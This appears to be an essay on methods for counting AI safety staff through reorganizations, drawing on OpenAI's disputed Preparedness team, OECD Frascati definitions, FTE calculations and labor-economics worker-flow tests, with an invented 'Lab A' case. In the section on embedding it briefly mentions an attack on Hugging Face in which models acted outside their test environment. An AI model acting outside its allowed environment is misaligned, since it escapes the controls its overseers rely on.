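Several pages about the event state the disbanding as fact, but they all trace back to the same newspaper report. One is the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated database entry dated two days before the denial, with a notice that it doesn't represent the OECD's official views. Engadget corrected its article but left in a reference to "staff cuts", which fits neither the correction nor Constantin's account.

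CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* is a useful source for OpenAI's reasons but unreliable on details. It calls the departing Denise Dresser the chief financial officer, but a colleague quoted in Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) says she led the revenue organization. It also lists AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment as predecessors of Preparedness. Preparedness had already changed heads in July 2024, two months before OpenAI announced Mission Alignment, so Mission Alignment can't have come first. A compiler who relied on CTech's list would record concurrent teams as successive ones.

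The choice of description makes a large difference to some counts. The size of Preparedness isn't public, so suppose it had 20 people besides its head, all of whom still do the same work:

| Counting rule | If the team ended | If the team continued |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in a list of safety teams that includes Preparedness | 20, then 0 | 20, then 20 |
| Everyone in teams with "safety" or "alignment" in the name | 0, then 0 or up to 20 | 0, then 0 |
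| Everyone whose work meets a fixed definition of safety | 20, then 20 | 20, then 20 |

With a list of teams, the count for these 20 people falls to zero if the compiler accepts the newspaper's account and stays level if the compiler accepts the company's. The rule based on two words in the name never included Preparedness, so its count could rise if OpenAI put the same people in a team with "safety" in its name. Only the work-based count is the same under both accounts, but this requires that everyone's work continued, which neither the newspaper nor the company has documented.

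### A continuity rule for teams

Statistical offices keep registers of businesses and have to decide whether a business that has changed is still the same one. Without a rule, a bakery that passes from parent to child would be counted as one closure and one start-up, even if nothing else had changed. The *Eurostat–OECD Manual on Business Demography Statistics* (2007) bases this decision on whether three things persist: the legal unit in control, the main activity and the location. In general, a business continues if only one of these changes and counts as new if two or more do. A bakery that only changes owner therefore continues, but if the new owner also turns it into a bookshop, the change is counted as a closure and a start-up.

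The manual also distinguishes two ways of dividing a business. In a split-off, one part keeps the identity of the original. In a break-up, no part does, and the original business ends.

For teams, the leader can stand in for control and the remit for activity. Location is of little use when everyone works in the same building or from home, so membership takes its place. The adapted rule is that a team continues if at least two of these hold:

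- The same person leads it.
- One successor unit has most of the old remit.
- At least half of the old members work in that unit and make up at least half of it.

The last condition has two parts because a large department can absorb a small team whole. If 20 people join a department of 300, they are all still in the same unit, but the department is hardly a continuation of their old team. The threshold of one half is a judgment, and a compiler who prefers another should set it before looking at the cases.

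Most of OpenAI's events are easy to classify this way. As far as is known, only the executive above Economic Research changed, so the team continued. Superalignment lost both leaders and its members moved to different projects, so it ended. Mission Alignment ended too, since its leader took another job and its members went to various teams. Safety Systems lost its head in July 2026, but nothing in the reports suggests that its remit or members changed much, so it probably continued.

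A change of leader is the weakest of the three tests. OpenAI moved Aleksander Madry out of his post as head of Preparedness in July 2024, and Obsolete reported that his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in the spring of 2025 to become an intern on a healthcare team. The company was advertising for a new head that December, according to Fortune (2025). A rule based on the leader alone would have counted the team as ended at least twice before the dispute began. Requiring two changes avoids this.

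Obsolete described the 2024 handover in two ways. In October 2024 it wrote that Madry's safety responsibilities had gone to a different team, but it later wrote that Candela had taken over the Preparedness team itself. The first account suggests that responsibilities moved between teams, while the second suggests that the same team got a new leader.

Applied to the events of July 2026, the rule gives opposite answers for the two accounts:

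| Test | Financial Times | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Same leader | no | no |
| Most of the remit in one successor | no, divided among existing teams | yes |
| Most members together in that unit | no, as far as reported | yes, by implication |
| Result | ended | continued |

The rule can't settle the dispute, but it narrows it to whether most of the former members still work together in some unit smaller than the whole organization under Jain, which an outsider could check. OpenAI's statement leaves this open, because the research leads who report to Jain could be running branches of one team or separate teams. OpenAI doesn't name a head of Preparedness in the statement, which perhaps makes separate teams a little more likely. But one team can have several leads, and the company says outright that the team exists.

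If new job postings, staff profiles or author lists refer to a current Preparedness team with people from more than one subject area, the team probably continued. If they refer only to separate biology and cyber teams, it probably broke up. Old profiles are poor evidence because people often take months to update them.

Until such evidence turns up, the log should list the event type as disputed, with both accounts and the date of the denial in the same row. A count by team name for the end of 2026 should give two figures, one with Preparedness and one without. A single figure based on the account that seems more plausible would hide a difference equal to the team's entire headcount.

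The reporting line is uncertain too. Constantin notes that OpenAI had not previously named the executive this work reports to. But Stan says that Heidecke's work as head of safety systems included preparedness evaluations, so at least some preparedness work may have come under the head of safety well before July. The compiler should record Jain as the executive in August 2026 and leave the arrangement's start date open.

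### Two readings of embedding

Companies tend to present embedding as a way of spreading safety work. CTech quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as saying that the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". One reasonable argument for this is that specialists who work beside the people training a model can find a problem while it's still easy to fix, and they know details that a separate team might learn only at the end. A central team that receives a finished model a few days before release has little time to change anything. Colleagues of embedded specialists may also take on some of the safety work.

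The other reading is that embedding removes an independent check. An embedded specialist may answer to a manager whose own success depends on releasing the model on time, and may find it harder to argue for a delay. Embedding can also leave no single team looking at all the risks together, which is Constantin's objection to the new arrangement for Preparedness. This could matter in cases like the attack on Hugging Face, which involved both hacking ability and models acting outside their test environment. Separate owners might each have seen only part of the problem. Some of the Microsoft staff whom Schiffer and Newton interviewed also worried about losing a team that looked at products as a whole.

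OpenAI can fairly answer that its research leads report to the head of safety and not to product managers, which makes this case different from moving specialists into product teams. But the July reorganization put the safety teams under an executive who also runs research, so they are inside part of the organization they are meant to check. Companies often have their internal auditors report to the board to avoid much the same problem.

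A headcount can test parts of both readings. If embedding spreads safety work, then a year or so later the work-based count should include people who were never in the old team. If embedding dilutes the work, the original members may still be there but spend less time on it. If 20 full-time specialists start spending only 60 percent of their time on safety, headcount stays at 20 while FTE falls to 12. If 30 engineers also start spending a tenth of their time on safety, headcount rises to 50 but FTE recovers only to 15. Safety work would then have been both spread and diluted, but headcount alone would show only the spread.

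A headcount doesn't show whether safety staff can stop a release. A team of twenty is counted the same way whether it can only advise or the company needs its approval. The reporting-line column offers a clue, but the log could also include a column for who must sign off before a model is released. It would then show if that authority passed from a safety team to the head of research, a change that might matter more than the number of staff, even if every count stayed the same that year.

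## Defining safety work independently of team names

Counting staff by the work they do could avoid disputes like the one over OpenAI's Preparedness team, but it needs a written definition of safety work that an outsider could apply. A good model is the definition of research and development in the OECD's Frascati Manual, which statistical offices use to identify researchers across companies that organize and label them differently.

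### How the OECD recognizes R&D

The OECD defines R&D as creative, systematic work that aims to add to the stock of knowledge and find new applications for it. An activity has to meet five criteria:

- It is novel. In a business, the findings must be new to the whole industry, so reverse engineering a competitor's product doesn't count.
- It is creative, in that it rests on original ideas and goes beyond routine changes to a product.
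- It is uncertain. Nobody can say at the start exactly what the result will be, or how much time and money it will take.
- It is systematic. Someone plans it, budgets for it and keeps records.
- Its results are transferable or reproducible, so other researchers could build on them, even if only inside the same company.

None of the criteria mentions a department. The OECD gives the example of small engineering firms that have no research department and do their R&D under the heading "design and drawing". Conversely, a pilot plant stops counting as R&D when the experiments end and ordinary commercial production begins, even if the company still calls it a pilot plant.

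Similar tasks can differ in whether they count as R&D. A routine autopsy is medical care, but a special investigation of deaths to find the side effects of a cancer treatment is R&D. Routine tests don't count even when research staff run them, but the time a testing laboratory's staff spend devising better tests does.

When an activity mixes research with something else, the OECD often classifies it by its main purpose. A pilot plant counts as R&D if its main purpose is to gather engineering data, even if the company sells what it makes there. In other cases, the OECD counts only part of the activity. The first of a new line of icebreakers may consist almost entirely of existing technology, so only the extra cost of its experimental features counts. A few boundaries are conventions. The first three phases of a clinical trial can count as R&D, while a fourth phase, after the drug is approved,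 counts only if it brings a further scientific or technological advance.

The OECD lets statisticians assume that most projects at a research institute or research university are R&D, but they should check projects at ordinary businesses against the five criteria. Similarly, someone counting safety staff could reasonably include nearly everyone at a small nonprofit that does only alignment research, but would have to examine the work itself at a frontier developer, where safety staff are a small minority.

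### What stayed the same over seven editions

According to Kuusisto and Flowers (2024), in *Frascati Manual and Evolution in the Collection of Data on Work*, the first edition of the Frascati Manual, from 1963, counted work as R&D if it broke new ground but not if it followed an established pattern. The edition's method for measuring R&D was to start with everything that specialized research organizations do, subtract the part that isn't research, and add the research done elsewhere.

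The same recipe works for safety staff. Rearranging the earlier equation for a team-name count gives the work-based count:

$$W = N - O + U.$$

Anyone counting safety staff can therefore start from an existing count based on team names, subtract the people in it who do other work ($O$), and add the safety staff outside those teams ($U$).

Later editions changed the guidance on staff several times:

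| Edition | Change that matters for counting people |
|---|---|
| 1963 | three classes of staff, defined largely by training |
| 1970 | closer fit with United Nations economic classifications |
| 1976 | social sciences and humanities added |
| 1981 | mostly redrafting; a supplement on universities followed in 1989 |
| 1994 | much of the university supplement moved into the main text |
| 2002 | guidance on staff substantially revised; figures by sex and age proposed |
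| 2015 | five criteria set out together; clearer rules for students and for outside contributors |

(Kuusisto and Flowers date the fourth edition to 1987, but the OECD's own history gives 1981.)

The 1976 change is the clearest example of how a count can rise without any new work. A country that adopted the wider scope could add economists and historians who had been doing research all along. The move away from classifying staff by training could raise the number of researchers without changing the total. An experienced technician without a degree who designs experiments would probably have been counted as a technician in 1963, but can be counted as a researcher under the 2015 rules.

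The OECD has kept the core definition nearly constant. When it prepared the 2015 edition, users stressed that they wanted to keep the historical series. Many countries also cite the manual in their laws, sometimes in rules on tax relief, so a new definition could change who qualifies. Since 2008, the definition has also determined which spending counts as investment under the international standard for national accounts, which affects gross domestic product.

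The OECD mostly added new subjects alongside its old series. It gave tax relief for R&D its own chapter, separate from the long-running figures on business spending. It put frequently changing classifications in online annexes, which it can update without changing the definition. A compiler of safety counts could do the same by writing a short, stable definition, numbering its versions, and keeping examples in a separate list. The compiler could then add new kinds of work to the list, such as monitoring AI agents inside the company, without changing the definition.

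### Which people count

The OECD sorts R&D personnel by what they do. Researchers conceive or create new knowledge, and managers who plan the scientific side of a project count as researchers. Technicians carry out technical tasks, usually under a researcher's supervision. Other supporting staff include the craftspeople, secretaries and administrators who work directly on a project.

Statistics should classify people by the work they do, not by their job title, degree, seniority or type of contract. If someone with the title of researcher works as a technician on a particular project, that work should be recorded as a technician's. This rule suits AI companies, where many employees have the title "member of technical staff", which can apply to both an alignment researcher and a database engineer.

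The OECD counts supporting staff as R&D personnel only if they directly serve R&D. An accountant who manages one research team's budget counts, but if the company's general accounting branch manages that budget, nobody in the branch does. Canteen workers, cleaners, guards and central personnel departments are also left out. By this rule, a recruiter who works only for the safety teams would count, but one who serves the whole company would not. Recording supporting staff as a separate class lets readers exclude them from the total.

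The 2015 edition also separates internal from external personnel. Internal personnel are the organization's own staff who contribute to its R&D. External personnel, such as consultants, temporary agency workers and some doctoral students, work for someone else or for themselves but are fully integrated into the organization's R&D projects. If the organization buys finished research from another organization, the seller should count the staff who produced it.

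To count as external personnel, people must be identifiable individuals. If a staffing agency supplies a clerk and can send a different one without asking, the clerk doesn't count as R&D personnel, although the agency's fee is part of the cost of R&D.

For an AI company, a biologist on contract who joins the evaluation team for six months would be external personnel. An outside firm that tests a model and delivers a report has sold the company a service. People who rate a model's answers for a labeling contractor don't count if the contractor can replace them freely. Internal and external staff should be reported separately, because a company that moves 20 contractors onto its payroll raises its internal count by 20 with no change in the work.

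### Calculating full-time equivalents

To find one person's contribution in full-time equivalents (FTE), multiply three fractions: the share of a full-time job that the person works, the share of that time spent on safety, and the share of the year. Suppose a company has these five people, all still there on December 31:

| Person (invented) | Share of full-time job | Share spent on safety | Share of year | FTE |
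|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment researcher | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Product engineer | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Evaluator who joined in July | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Part-time contractor who joined in July | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Lawyer | 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |

The lawyer falls below the OECD's threshold of a tenth of a year and is excluded from both figures, which leaves a headcount of 4 and 1.92 FTE. Including the lawyer would raise the headcount by 25 percent but FTE by less than 3 percent. The threshold affects headcount much more than FTE, especially at a company where many people do a little safety work.

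FTE should not normally exceed headcount, but when a team closes partway through the year, FTE for the year can exceed the headcount on a fixed date. If a team of 40 full-time people leaves at the end of June, it adds 20 FTE to the year's total and nobody to the headcount on December 31. Outsiders can avoid the mismatch by estimating both figures for the same date, using each person's working pattern then.

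The hardest part is finding out how people divide their time. Universities have the same problem because most academics both teach and do research. Many countries therefore run time-use surveys, which ask a sample of academics what percentage of their working time goes to research, teaching and other tasks. Statisticians turn the answers into coefficients and multiply them by the number of staff. If academics spend an average of 40 percent of their time on research, 1,000 of them count as 400 full-time equivalent (FTE) researchers.

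The OECD recommends surveying researchers directly and covering every typical part of the year, for instance with one week when lectures are running and one when they aren't. For AI companies, the equivalent might be a week before a model release and an ordinary week. Suppose 200 product engineers spend 30 percent of their time on safety in the 10 weeks a year before releases, and 5 percent in the other 40 working weeks. They average 10 percent over the year, or 20 FTE. A survey only before releases would give 60 FTE, and one only in ordinary weeks would give 10.

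A new survey can itself break the series. The OECD suggests repeating time-use surveys at least every five years, and statisticians may use the old coefficient in between. If the true share of research time drifts down from 40 to 35 percent over five years, the published figure for the 1,000 academics can stay at 400 FTE and then suddenly fall to 350. The same fall would appear if nothing had changed except the wording of the question. Either way, the new figure needs a break flag. (Several national R&D series have broken because of changes in surveys.)

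An AI company could run this kind of survey among its staff. Outsiders who interview staff instead should at least ask the same questions each time. Asking "What share of your time goes to safety?" lets people apply their own definitions of safety. Asking about time spent on specific tasks works better because the compiler can decide afterward which tasks count as safety work.

### A sample definition

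The OECD's criteria can't simply be copied, because they identify research and much safety work isn't research. Someone who blocks attacks by known methods prevents harm without discovering anything. A definition of safety work therefore needs to start from the harm:

Safety work is work done mainly to prevent, detect or limit serious harm from AI systems, or to find out how such harm could arise. Serious harm means death, serious injury or abuse, major damage to property or infrastructure, or people losing control of an AI system. The harm may result from the system's own behavior or from someone misusing the system.

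To apply it to a person, the compiler asks four questions about the person's work on the date of the count:

1. Which serious harm does the work address?
2. Would the company have little reason to pay for the work if that harm were impossible?
3. Does the person do the work directly, or support only the people who do it?
4. Does it take up more than half of the person's working time?

The person counts if the first question has a specific answer and the answer to each of the others is yes. If there isn't enough evidence to answer a question, the compiler should record "unknown" rather than guess. Anyone who wants to count only safety research can also apply the OECD's five criteria.

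The second question matters most because companies have many reasons to make a model reliable, and without this question almost any improvement could count as safety work. Because the question is hypothetical, two careful people will sometimes answer it differently. Written examples help keep answers consistent.

The fourth question excludes an engineer who spends one day a week on safety. Compilers who can estimate time shares should also publish an FTE figure that includes such people. That figure could be higher than the work-based count because it covers more people.

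### Hard cases

Some kinds of work can fall on either side of the definition:

| Work | Counts | Doesn't count |
|---|---|---|
| Training models to refuse requests | refusing help with weapons or cyberattacks | refusing requests that might embarrass the company |
| Security | stopping thieves from copying a model and removing its safeguards | protecting payroll data |
| Content enforcement | finding customers who use a model for serious crimes | removing spam |
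| Policy research | studying how governments could control dangerous models | lobbying and press relations |
| Capability evaluations | testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon | measuring coding skill for a product launch |

Refusal training is hard to classify because the same people often teach a model both to refuse dangerous requests and to stop refusing harmless ones, and the second task mainly makes the product more useful. A person who does both should be classified by whichever takes more time. If fixing needless refusals is part of building a safeguard that customers will tolerate, it should be counted as work on the safeguard.

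Security measures often protect everything a company has. A firewall keeps intruders away from both the models and the payroll, and the company would need it even if its models were harmless. Most general security staff therefore don't count as safety staff under the second question, while a group that works only on protecting the models does. By contrast, the OECD counts inventing a new encryption technique as R&D but not applying a standard one, regardless of what the technique protects.

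A count of safety work can include content enforcement staff whom a count of safety research would leave out. A reviewer whose job is to ban accounts linked to weapons trafficking does safety work by the sample definition. Under the OECD's criteria, the same job would be routine and wouldn't count as research, though designing a new way to detect such accounts might.

For policy work, the OECD counts as R&D studies that give decision makers a thorough understanding of a subject, but excludes policy advice, legal advice and public relations. It also warns that some consultancy is wrongly presented as R&D. Compilers should apply this distinction whatever a study concludes. A careful study that finds a proposed safety law unnecessary is still policy research on safety, and leaving it out would make the count depend on the compiler's politics.

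A company that measures how well its model breaks into computer systems may use the result to decide on safeguards, to impress customers, or both. How the company uses the result is the best evidence of whether the testing is safety work. It probably is if a written safety policy ties release decisions to the result, and probably isn't if the result appears only in a product announcement.

### When safety work is also capability work

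One can object that no definition will separate safety from capabilities, because much research advances both. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Alignment researchers helped develop it to make models do what people want, and it also helped turn language models into successful products. If even the people doing the work are unsure of its main purpose, an outsider is unlikely to identify it. Companies would also have an incentive to describe ordinary product work as safety.

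The objection is serious, but it also applies to R&D statistics. The OECD's definition of R&D also depends on purpose, and companies that can claim tax relief have an incentive to label ordinary engineering as research. Statisticians have still found the definition useful for decades, partly because most activities are easy to classify. It is less certain that most safety work is easy to classify, since a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is almost by nature useful to customers.

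The compiler can handle the overlap between safety and capability work in three ways: assign each person to one side by primary purpose, divide each person fractionally between the two, or create a separate class for dual-use work. Suppose a team has 20 people, of whom 8 do only safety work, 4 do only capability work, and 8 do work that serves both. The compiler judges that 5 of the 8 people doing dual-use work are mainly interested in safety.

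| Method | Result for the team of 20 (invented) |
|---|---|
| Primary purpose | 13 safety staff |
| Fractions, with dual-use work counted as half | 12 |
| Separate dual-use class | 8 safety staff and 8 dual-use staff |

Counting by primary purpose gives a single total in whole people, which is easy to compare from year to year. But the total depends on close judgments. Another compiler who thought that only 3 of the 8 were mainly interested in safety would report 11, which is 2 fewer even though nothing at the company had changed.

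Fractions work well when a person divides the week between different tasks, since each hour belongs to one of them, but badly when a single task serves both safety and capabilities. An hour spent improving human feedback serves both throughout, so counting half of it as safety work is arbitrary. The OECD can charge an icebreaker's experimental features to R&D because they have their own cost, but dual-use research often has no part that can be priced separately.

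A separate class is the most transparent option because it shows that the number of safety staff is between 8 and 16, depending on how one treats the overlap. But the class may grow to include most of a company's researchers, which would make the range too wide to be useful. Readers can also pick whichever end of the range suits their argument.

It is probably best to mark dual-use staff separately in the underlying records and publish the primary-purpose count with the range beside it. Anyone who disagrees with the borderline classifications can then redo them without researching every person again.

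### Lab A at the end of 2023

At Lab A, the invented developer, all 30 people in Alignment meet the primary-purpose definition. In Policy Research, 10 of the 15 mainly study dangers from advanced models, and the other 5 study subjects such as the use of AI in schools. In Usage Enforcement, 15 of the 45 mainly investigate serious misuse, and the other 30 handle spam and other minor abuse.

The example assumes that nobody elsewhere in the company qualifies. The team-name count was 30, and everyone in it qualifies, so $N = 30$ and $O = 0$. The other two teams contain 25 people who qualify, so $U = 25$ and

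$$W = 30 - 0 + 25 = 55.$$

A narrower or broader boundary would give a very different figure:

| Boundary (invented figures) | Alignment | Policy Research | Usage Enforcement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: alignment research only | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Primary purpose: serious harm | 30 | 10 | 15 | 55 |
| Broad: any harm from AI, however minor | 30 | 15 | 45 | 90 |

The narrow boundary suits someone who wants to know how many people are trying to make future systems controllable. It's also the easiest to apply from outside a company, because alignment researchers tend to publish under their own names. But it misses everyone who deals with misuse, so a company could eliminate that work without changing the count.

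The broad boundary has the opposite weakness because it includes enforcement work, which grows with the number of customers. If Lab A doubled its customers and therefore doubled Usage Enforcement to 90 people, the broad count would rise from 90 to 135 with no new people working on the risks of more capable models. The primary-purpose count would also rise, from 55 to 70, if the proportions stayed the same. Publishing the three columns separately would show where the growth came from.

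The definition raises Lab A's 2023 figure from 30 to 55. The 2024 figure of 65 isn't yet comparable, because it counts everyone in Safety Systems and nobody has asked the four questions about any of them.

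## Tracing people through a reorganization

The four questions in the sample definition apply to individuals, who may be spread across the company or have left it after a reorganization. Tracing them takes much longer than reading an organization chart, but most safety teams are probably small enough for one person to trace by hand.

### Drawing up the roster

The compiler starts with a roster of everyone in the affected teams on a date before anyone began to move. People may start moving weeks before the announcement, as they did with OpenAI's Superalignment team.

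Four kinds of source are useful, and each misses different people:

- Author lists of research papers are good evidence of what someone worked on. They lag, because a paper may appear months after the work ended, and they omit people who don't publish.
- System cards, the reports on tests and risks that developers release with new models, sometimes credit the people who ran the tests. They can reveal evaluators who never write papers.
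- Team pages, including archived copies, give membership on a known date, but only for the teams a company chooses to show.
- Professional profiles give job titles with start and end dates, and cover many people who appear in none of the other sources.

A compiler who starts late can also use profiles collected today to approximate a company's staff in earlier years, because a LinkedIn search returns everyone who lists the company as a past or current employer. The search misses people who have deleted their profiles or never had one. *The Missing Link?* (Berry, Maloney and Neumark, 2024) used public LinkedIn profiles to study the workforces of seven companies.

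The roster should include people who don't meet the safety definition, since some of them may move into safety work later. For Lab A, the invented developer, that means all 90 people in the three teams, not just the 55 in scope.

Next, the compiler has to match identities across sources. The same person may appear with an initial on a paper and a full name on a profile, and two researchers may share a name. Requiring a second point of agreement, such as a previous employer or a regular co-author, is safer. Researchers at the U.S. Census Bureau measured the effect of bad matches by comparing workforce statistics before and after correcting errors in the personal identifiers on wage records. Even a very conservative correction showed average biases of 0.25 to 15 percent in the statistics on flows. A failed match can make someone who stayed count as both a departure and a hire. These two errors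 cancel out in the headcount but inflate the counts of departures and hires.

### Sorting outcomes and adding hires

The compiler then records each person's employer, team and work on two fixed dates, such as December 31 before and after the reorganization. Everyone who was doing safety work on the first date goes into one of four groups: stayed in safety work, moved to other work at the same company, left the company, or untraced. Someone who moves to a product team and keeps doing safety work has stayed in safety work. (The untraced need a group of their own because the compiler can later put bounds on what they might be doing.)

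A roster from before the event can only shrink. If a company loses 10 of its 50 safety staff and hires 10 others, tracing the original 50 gives 40, although the company still has 50. The compiler therefore needs a second roster for the later date, which also shows who joined. With $W_0$ and $W_1$ as the work-based counts on the two dates,

$$W_1 = W_0 - L - C + H + T,$$

where $L$ is the number of safety staff who left, $C$ the number who changed to other work, $H$ the number of new hires doing safety work, and $T$ the number of existing employees who took it up.

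The compiler should use the same sources and search equally hard for both rosters. A compiler who searches harder the second time will find people who were there all along and may record them as hires. Checking the start date of every apparent hire catches most of these mistakes.

### What happened at Lab A

Lab A's three teams had all disappeared by the end of 2024. Some of their members were in Safety Systems. Others were in Post-training, which refines models after their initial training, or in Global Affairs, which deals with governments. Tracing gives these invented figures:

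| Team in 2023 | Place at end of 2024 | People | In scope, 2023 | In scope, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Safety Systems | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Alignment | Post-training | 18 | 18 | 12 |
| Alignment | left | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Policy Research | Safety Systems | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Policy Research | Global Affairs | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Policy Research | left | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Usage Enforcement | Safety Systems | 45 | 15 | 15 |
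| none (new hires) | Safety Systems | 11 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | | 101 | 55 | 42 |

Of the 55 people in scope in 2023, 12 left the company. Another 7 changed to other work, 6 of them in Post-training and 1 in Global Affairs. Nobody already at the company took up safety work, and 6 of the 11 hires were in scope, so

$$W_1 = 55 - 12 - 7 + 6 + 0 = 42.$$

The work-based count fell by 24 percent in the same year that the team-name count rose from 30 to 65. Safety Systems has 65 people, but only 28 of them do safety work by the definition. The other 14 people in the work-based count are in Post-training and Global Affairs.

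Of the 19 people who stopped doing safety work at Lab A, 7 still had jobs there, so counting only departures would have missed more than a third of the losses. Leaving out the hires would have overstated the decline, giving a count of 36 and a fall of 35 percent.

### How labor economists tell a closure from a new number

Labor economists trace workers in a similar way to spot false closures, such as when a bakery only changes owner. Government records identify each employer by an account number, which may change when the owner or legal form changes. To check whether a business really closed, economists look at whether its workers moved together to a new number.

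*Using Linked Employer-Employee Data to Understand Labor Markets and Improve Data Products* (Benedetto 2007) reprints a study by Benedetto, John Haltiwanger, Julia Lane and Kevin McKinney that used records from 18 U.S. states for 1992 to 2001. The economists grouped workers who moved from one employer number to another at about the same time. In 98 percent of cases the "group" was a single worker, which is ordinary job changing, so they kept only the roughly 4.6 million groups of five or more.

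They then asked what share of the old employer's workers had gone to the new one, and what share of the new employer's workers had come from the old one. In both cases, they counted 80 percent or more as a large share. The cutoff came from the data. Among groups that made up at least a tenth of an employer's staff, most accounted for either a small share or nearly everyone, and the number of groups jumped at 80 percent. The two shares suggest what happened:

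| | 80% or more of the new employer's staff came from the old one | Less than 80% did |
|---|---|---|
| 80% or more of the old employer's staff went to the new one | changed number | merger or acquisition |
| Less than 80% did | spin-off | unclear |

The economists also counted the old employer as closed only if it had fewer than five workers in each of the next two quarters and averaged less than a tenth of its former size. This allows for the few people who stay behind to finish the paperwork. They used the reverse test to identify new employers.

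Changed numbers accounted for about 3 percent of the groups but 14 percent of the workers in them, because whole businesses moved at once. In the clearest cases, where the old employer closed and the new one had just opened, about three quarters of the groups stayed in the same detailed industry, as expected if only the number had changed. More than half of all groups remained unclear, even after the economists set aside those involving temporary-help agencies.

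Hethey-Maier and Schmieder (2013), in *Does the Use of Worker Flows Improve the Analysis of Establishment Turnover?*, applied a similar method to German social security records. For each new establishment number, they found the largest group of workers who had come from the same previous establishment. If that group made up less than 30 percent of the staff, they classified the establishment as new. If it made up more than 80 percent, they usually classified the establishment as a continuation or spin-off of an old one. Between the two cutoffs, they considered it probably new. They put establishments with three or fewer workers in a separate class, because a single worker can shift the share by a third or more.

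Among establishment ID numbers with more than three employees, only about 35 to 40 percent of appearances and disappearances were likely to be real openings and closings. False closings were more common among large establishments. When an establishment with 100 or more workers disappeared from the records, its staff had clearly scattered in fewer than one case in four. The strictest correction reduced the estimated number of jobs created by new establishments by nearly half.

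Hethey-Maier and Schmieder tested their classification in three ways. They compared the year each number first appeared with the founding year the business gave in a survey. Among businesses that described themselves as new establishments, the correlation was 0.88 for those the method had classified as clearly new and slightly below zero for those it had classified as changes of number. Among self-described new firms or branches, the gap was narrower, at 0.82 against 0.49. The openings the method classified as real also rose and fell with the economy, while changes of number mostly didn't. Finally, workers suffered lasting earnings losses after a closing in which the staff scattered, but not after a change of number.

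A test similar to the earnings test is useful for safety teams. If the members of a "dissolved" team keep publishing the same kind of research with the same co-authors, the dissolution probably changed little about the work.

The method is now part of official statistics. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Successor-Predecessor File (SPF)* documentation, the bureau ignores groups of fewer than six workers. It links two employer numbers if 80 percent of the old employer's jobs move to the new one and the old one closes, or if 80 percent of the new employer's jobs come from the old one and the new one has just opened. It also links them if both shares are large, even if neither employer opened or closed. A smaller share is enough if the employer's report names a predecessor or successor. Someone counting safety staff could likewise accept weaker evidence of continuity when the company has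 announced where a team went.

### Teams of 10 to 50 people

These thresholds need some care when applied to a group as small as a safety team. *Successor/Predecessor Firms* (McKinney 2002) tested them in a pilot study of Florida employers. For one quarter of 1998, raising the percentage cutoff from 60 to 90 reduced the total number of links only slightly, from 16,431 to 16,337. Raising the minimum group size from about 5 people to about 25 cut the total from 16,372 to 2,758.

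A stricter percentage mostly moves links from one category to another, so the stable total behind McKinney's conclusion that the percentage matters little is somewhat misleading. Cases in which an employer closed and nearly all its workers went to the same place fell by more than a third, from 1,317 to 835. Those are the cases that matter to someone who wants to know whether a particular team continued.

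In a team of 10, each person is worth 10 percentage points, so ordinary turnover can push a team below the cutoff. Suppose a company renames a team of $n$ people and changes nothing else, and each member independently has a probability $q$ of leaving during the year. The chance that at least 80 percent are still together at the end is

$$P = \sum_{k=0}^{\lfloor 0.2n \rfloor} \binom{n}{k} q^k (1-q)^{n-k}.$$

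With $q$ at 10 percent, a team of 10 fails the test about 7 percent of the time, and a team of 50 about 1 percent. A cutoff of one half, as in the continuity rule for teams, almost never fails a team that was only renamed. But it is more likely to pass a team that did break up, which is one reason to look at the leader and remit as well. Comparing membership just before and just after the event, instead of a year apart, keeps ordinary turnover out of the calculation.

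A minimum of five or six people is too high for small teams, because it would miss four people who leave a team of ten together. The economists needed a minimum because two or three workers in a state can easily move between the same two employers by chance. This problem is in some ways worse inside one company, where the choice of teams is limited and five people may end up in the same one for unrelated reasons. A group that moves together is therefore weaker evidence of continuity between teams than between employers, and the compiler should check whether its members still work on the same thing.

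At Lab A, all 45 people in Usage Enforcement moved to Safety Systems, where they make up 69 percent of the staff. Benedetto's table would classify this as a merger or acquisition, and the Census Bureau's rule would link the two teams. Hethey-Maier and Schmieder would call the case unclear, because the group is too small a share of a newly created unit for the move to be a simple change of ID number. None of the three would link Safety Systems to Alignment, because only 4 of Alignment's 30 members went there, while 18 went to Post-training. Yet the team-name series compares Alignment's 30 people with Safety Systems' 65 as if Alignment had grown into Safety Systems.

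People can also leave a company together, as when a group of former OpenAI employees started Anthropic in 2021. A count for one company should record such a group as leavers, while a count for the whole field should still include them.

### An insider's roster at OpenAI

The best-known example of tracing at a frontier developer is Daniel Kokotajlo's count at OpenAI, where he worked on governance from 2022 until April 2024. In August 2024, he told Goldman that about 30 people had been working on issues related to AGI safety, and that steady departures that year had left about 16.

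An insider has a big advantage in drawing up such a roster, because colleagues know what someone does whatever their job title. Readers can also partly check the figure, because the article names eight people who left, as well as the two former heads of Superalignment. Including Kokotajlo, that accounts for up to 11 of the roughly 14 departures.

Both figures are approximate. If "about 30" means 28 to 32 and "about 16" means 15 to 17, then between 39 and 53 percent of the group had left. Kokotajlo gave no exact starting date or written definition. By August he had been gone for four months, so he presumably based the later figure on public announcements and on friends who still worked there.

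The 16 are the remaining members of the original group, and the article doesn't mention anyone hired since. If OpenAI had recruited five people for the same work in those months, it would have had about 21. The equivalent figure for Lab A is 36, not 42, if everyone who stayed at the company kept doing safety work. That assumption may not hold at OpenAI. Kokotajlo said that some of those who remained had moved to other teams where they could work on similar projects, but he didn't say how many had moved or whether the others still did safety work. The roster also leaves out employees who worked on the safety of OpenAI's existing models.

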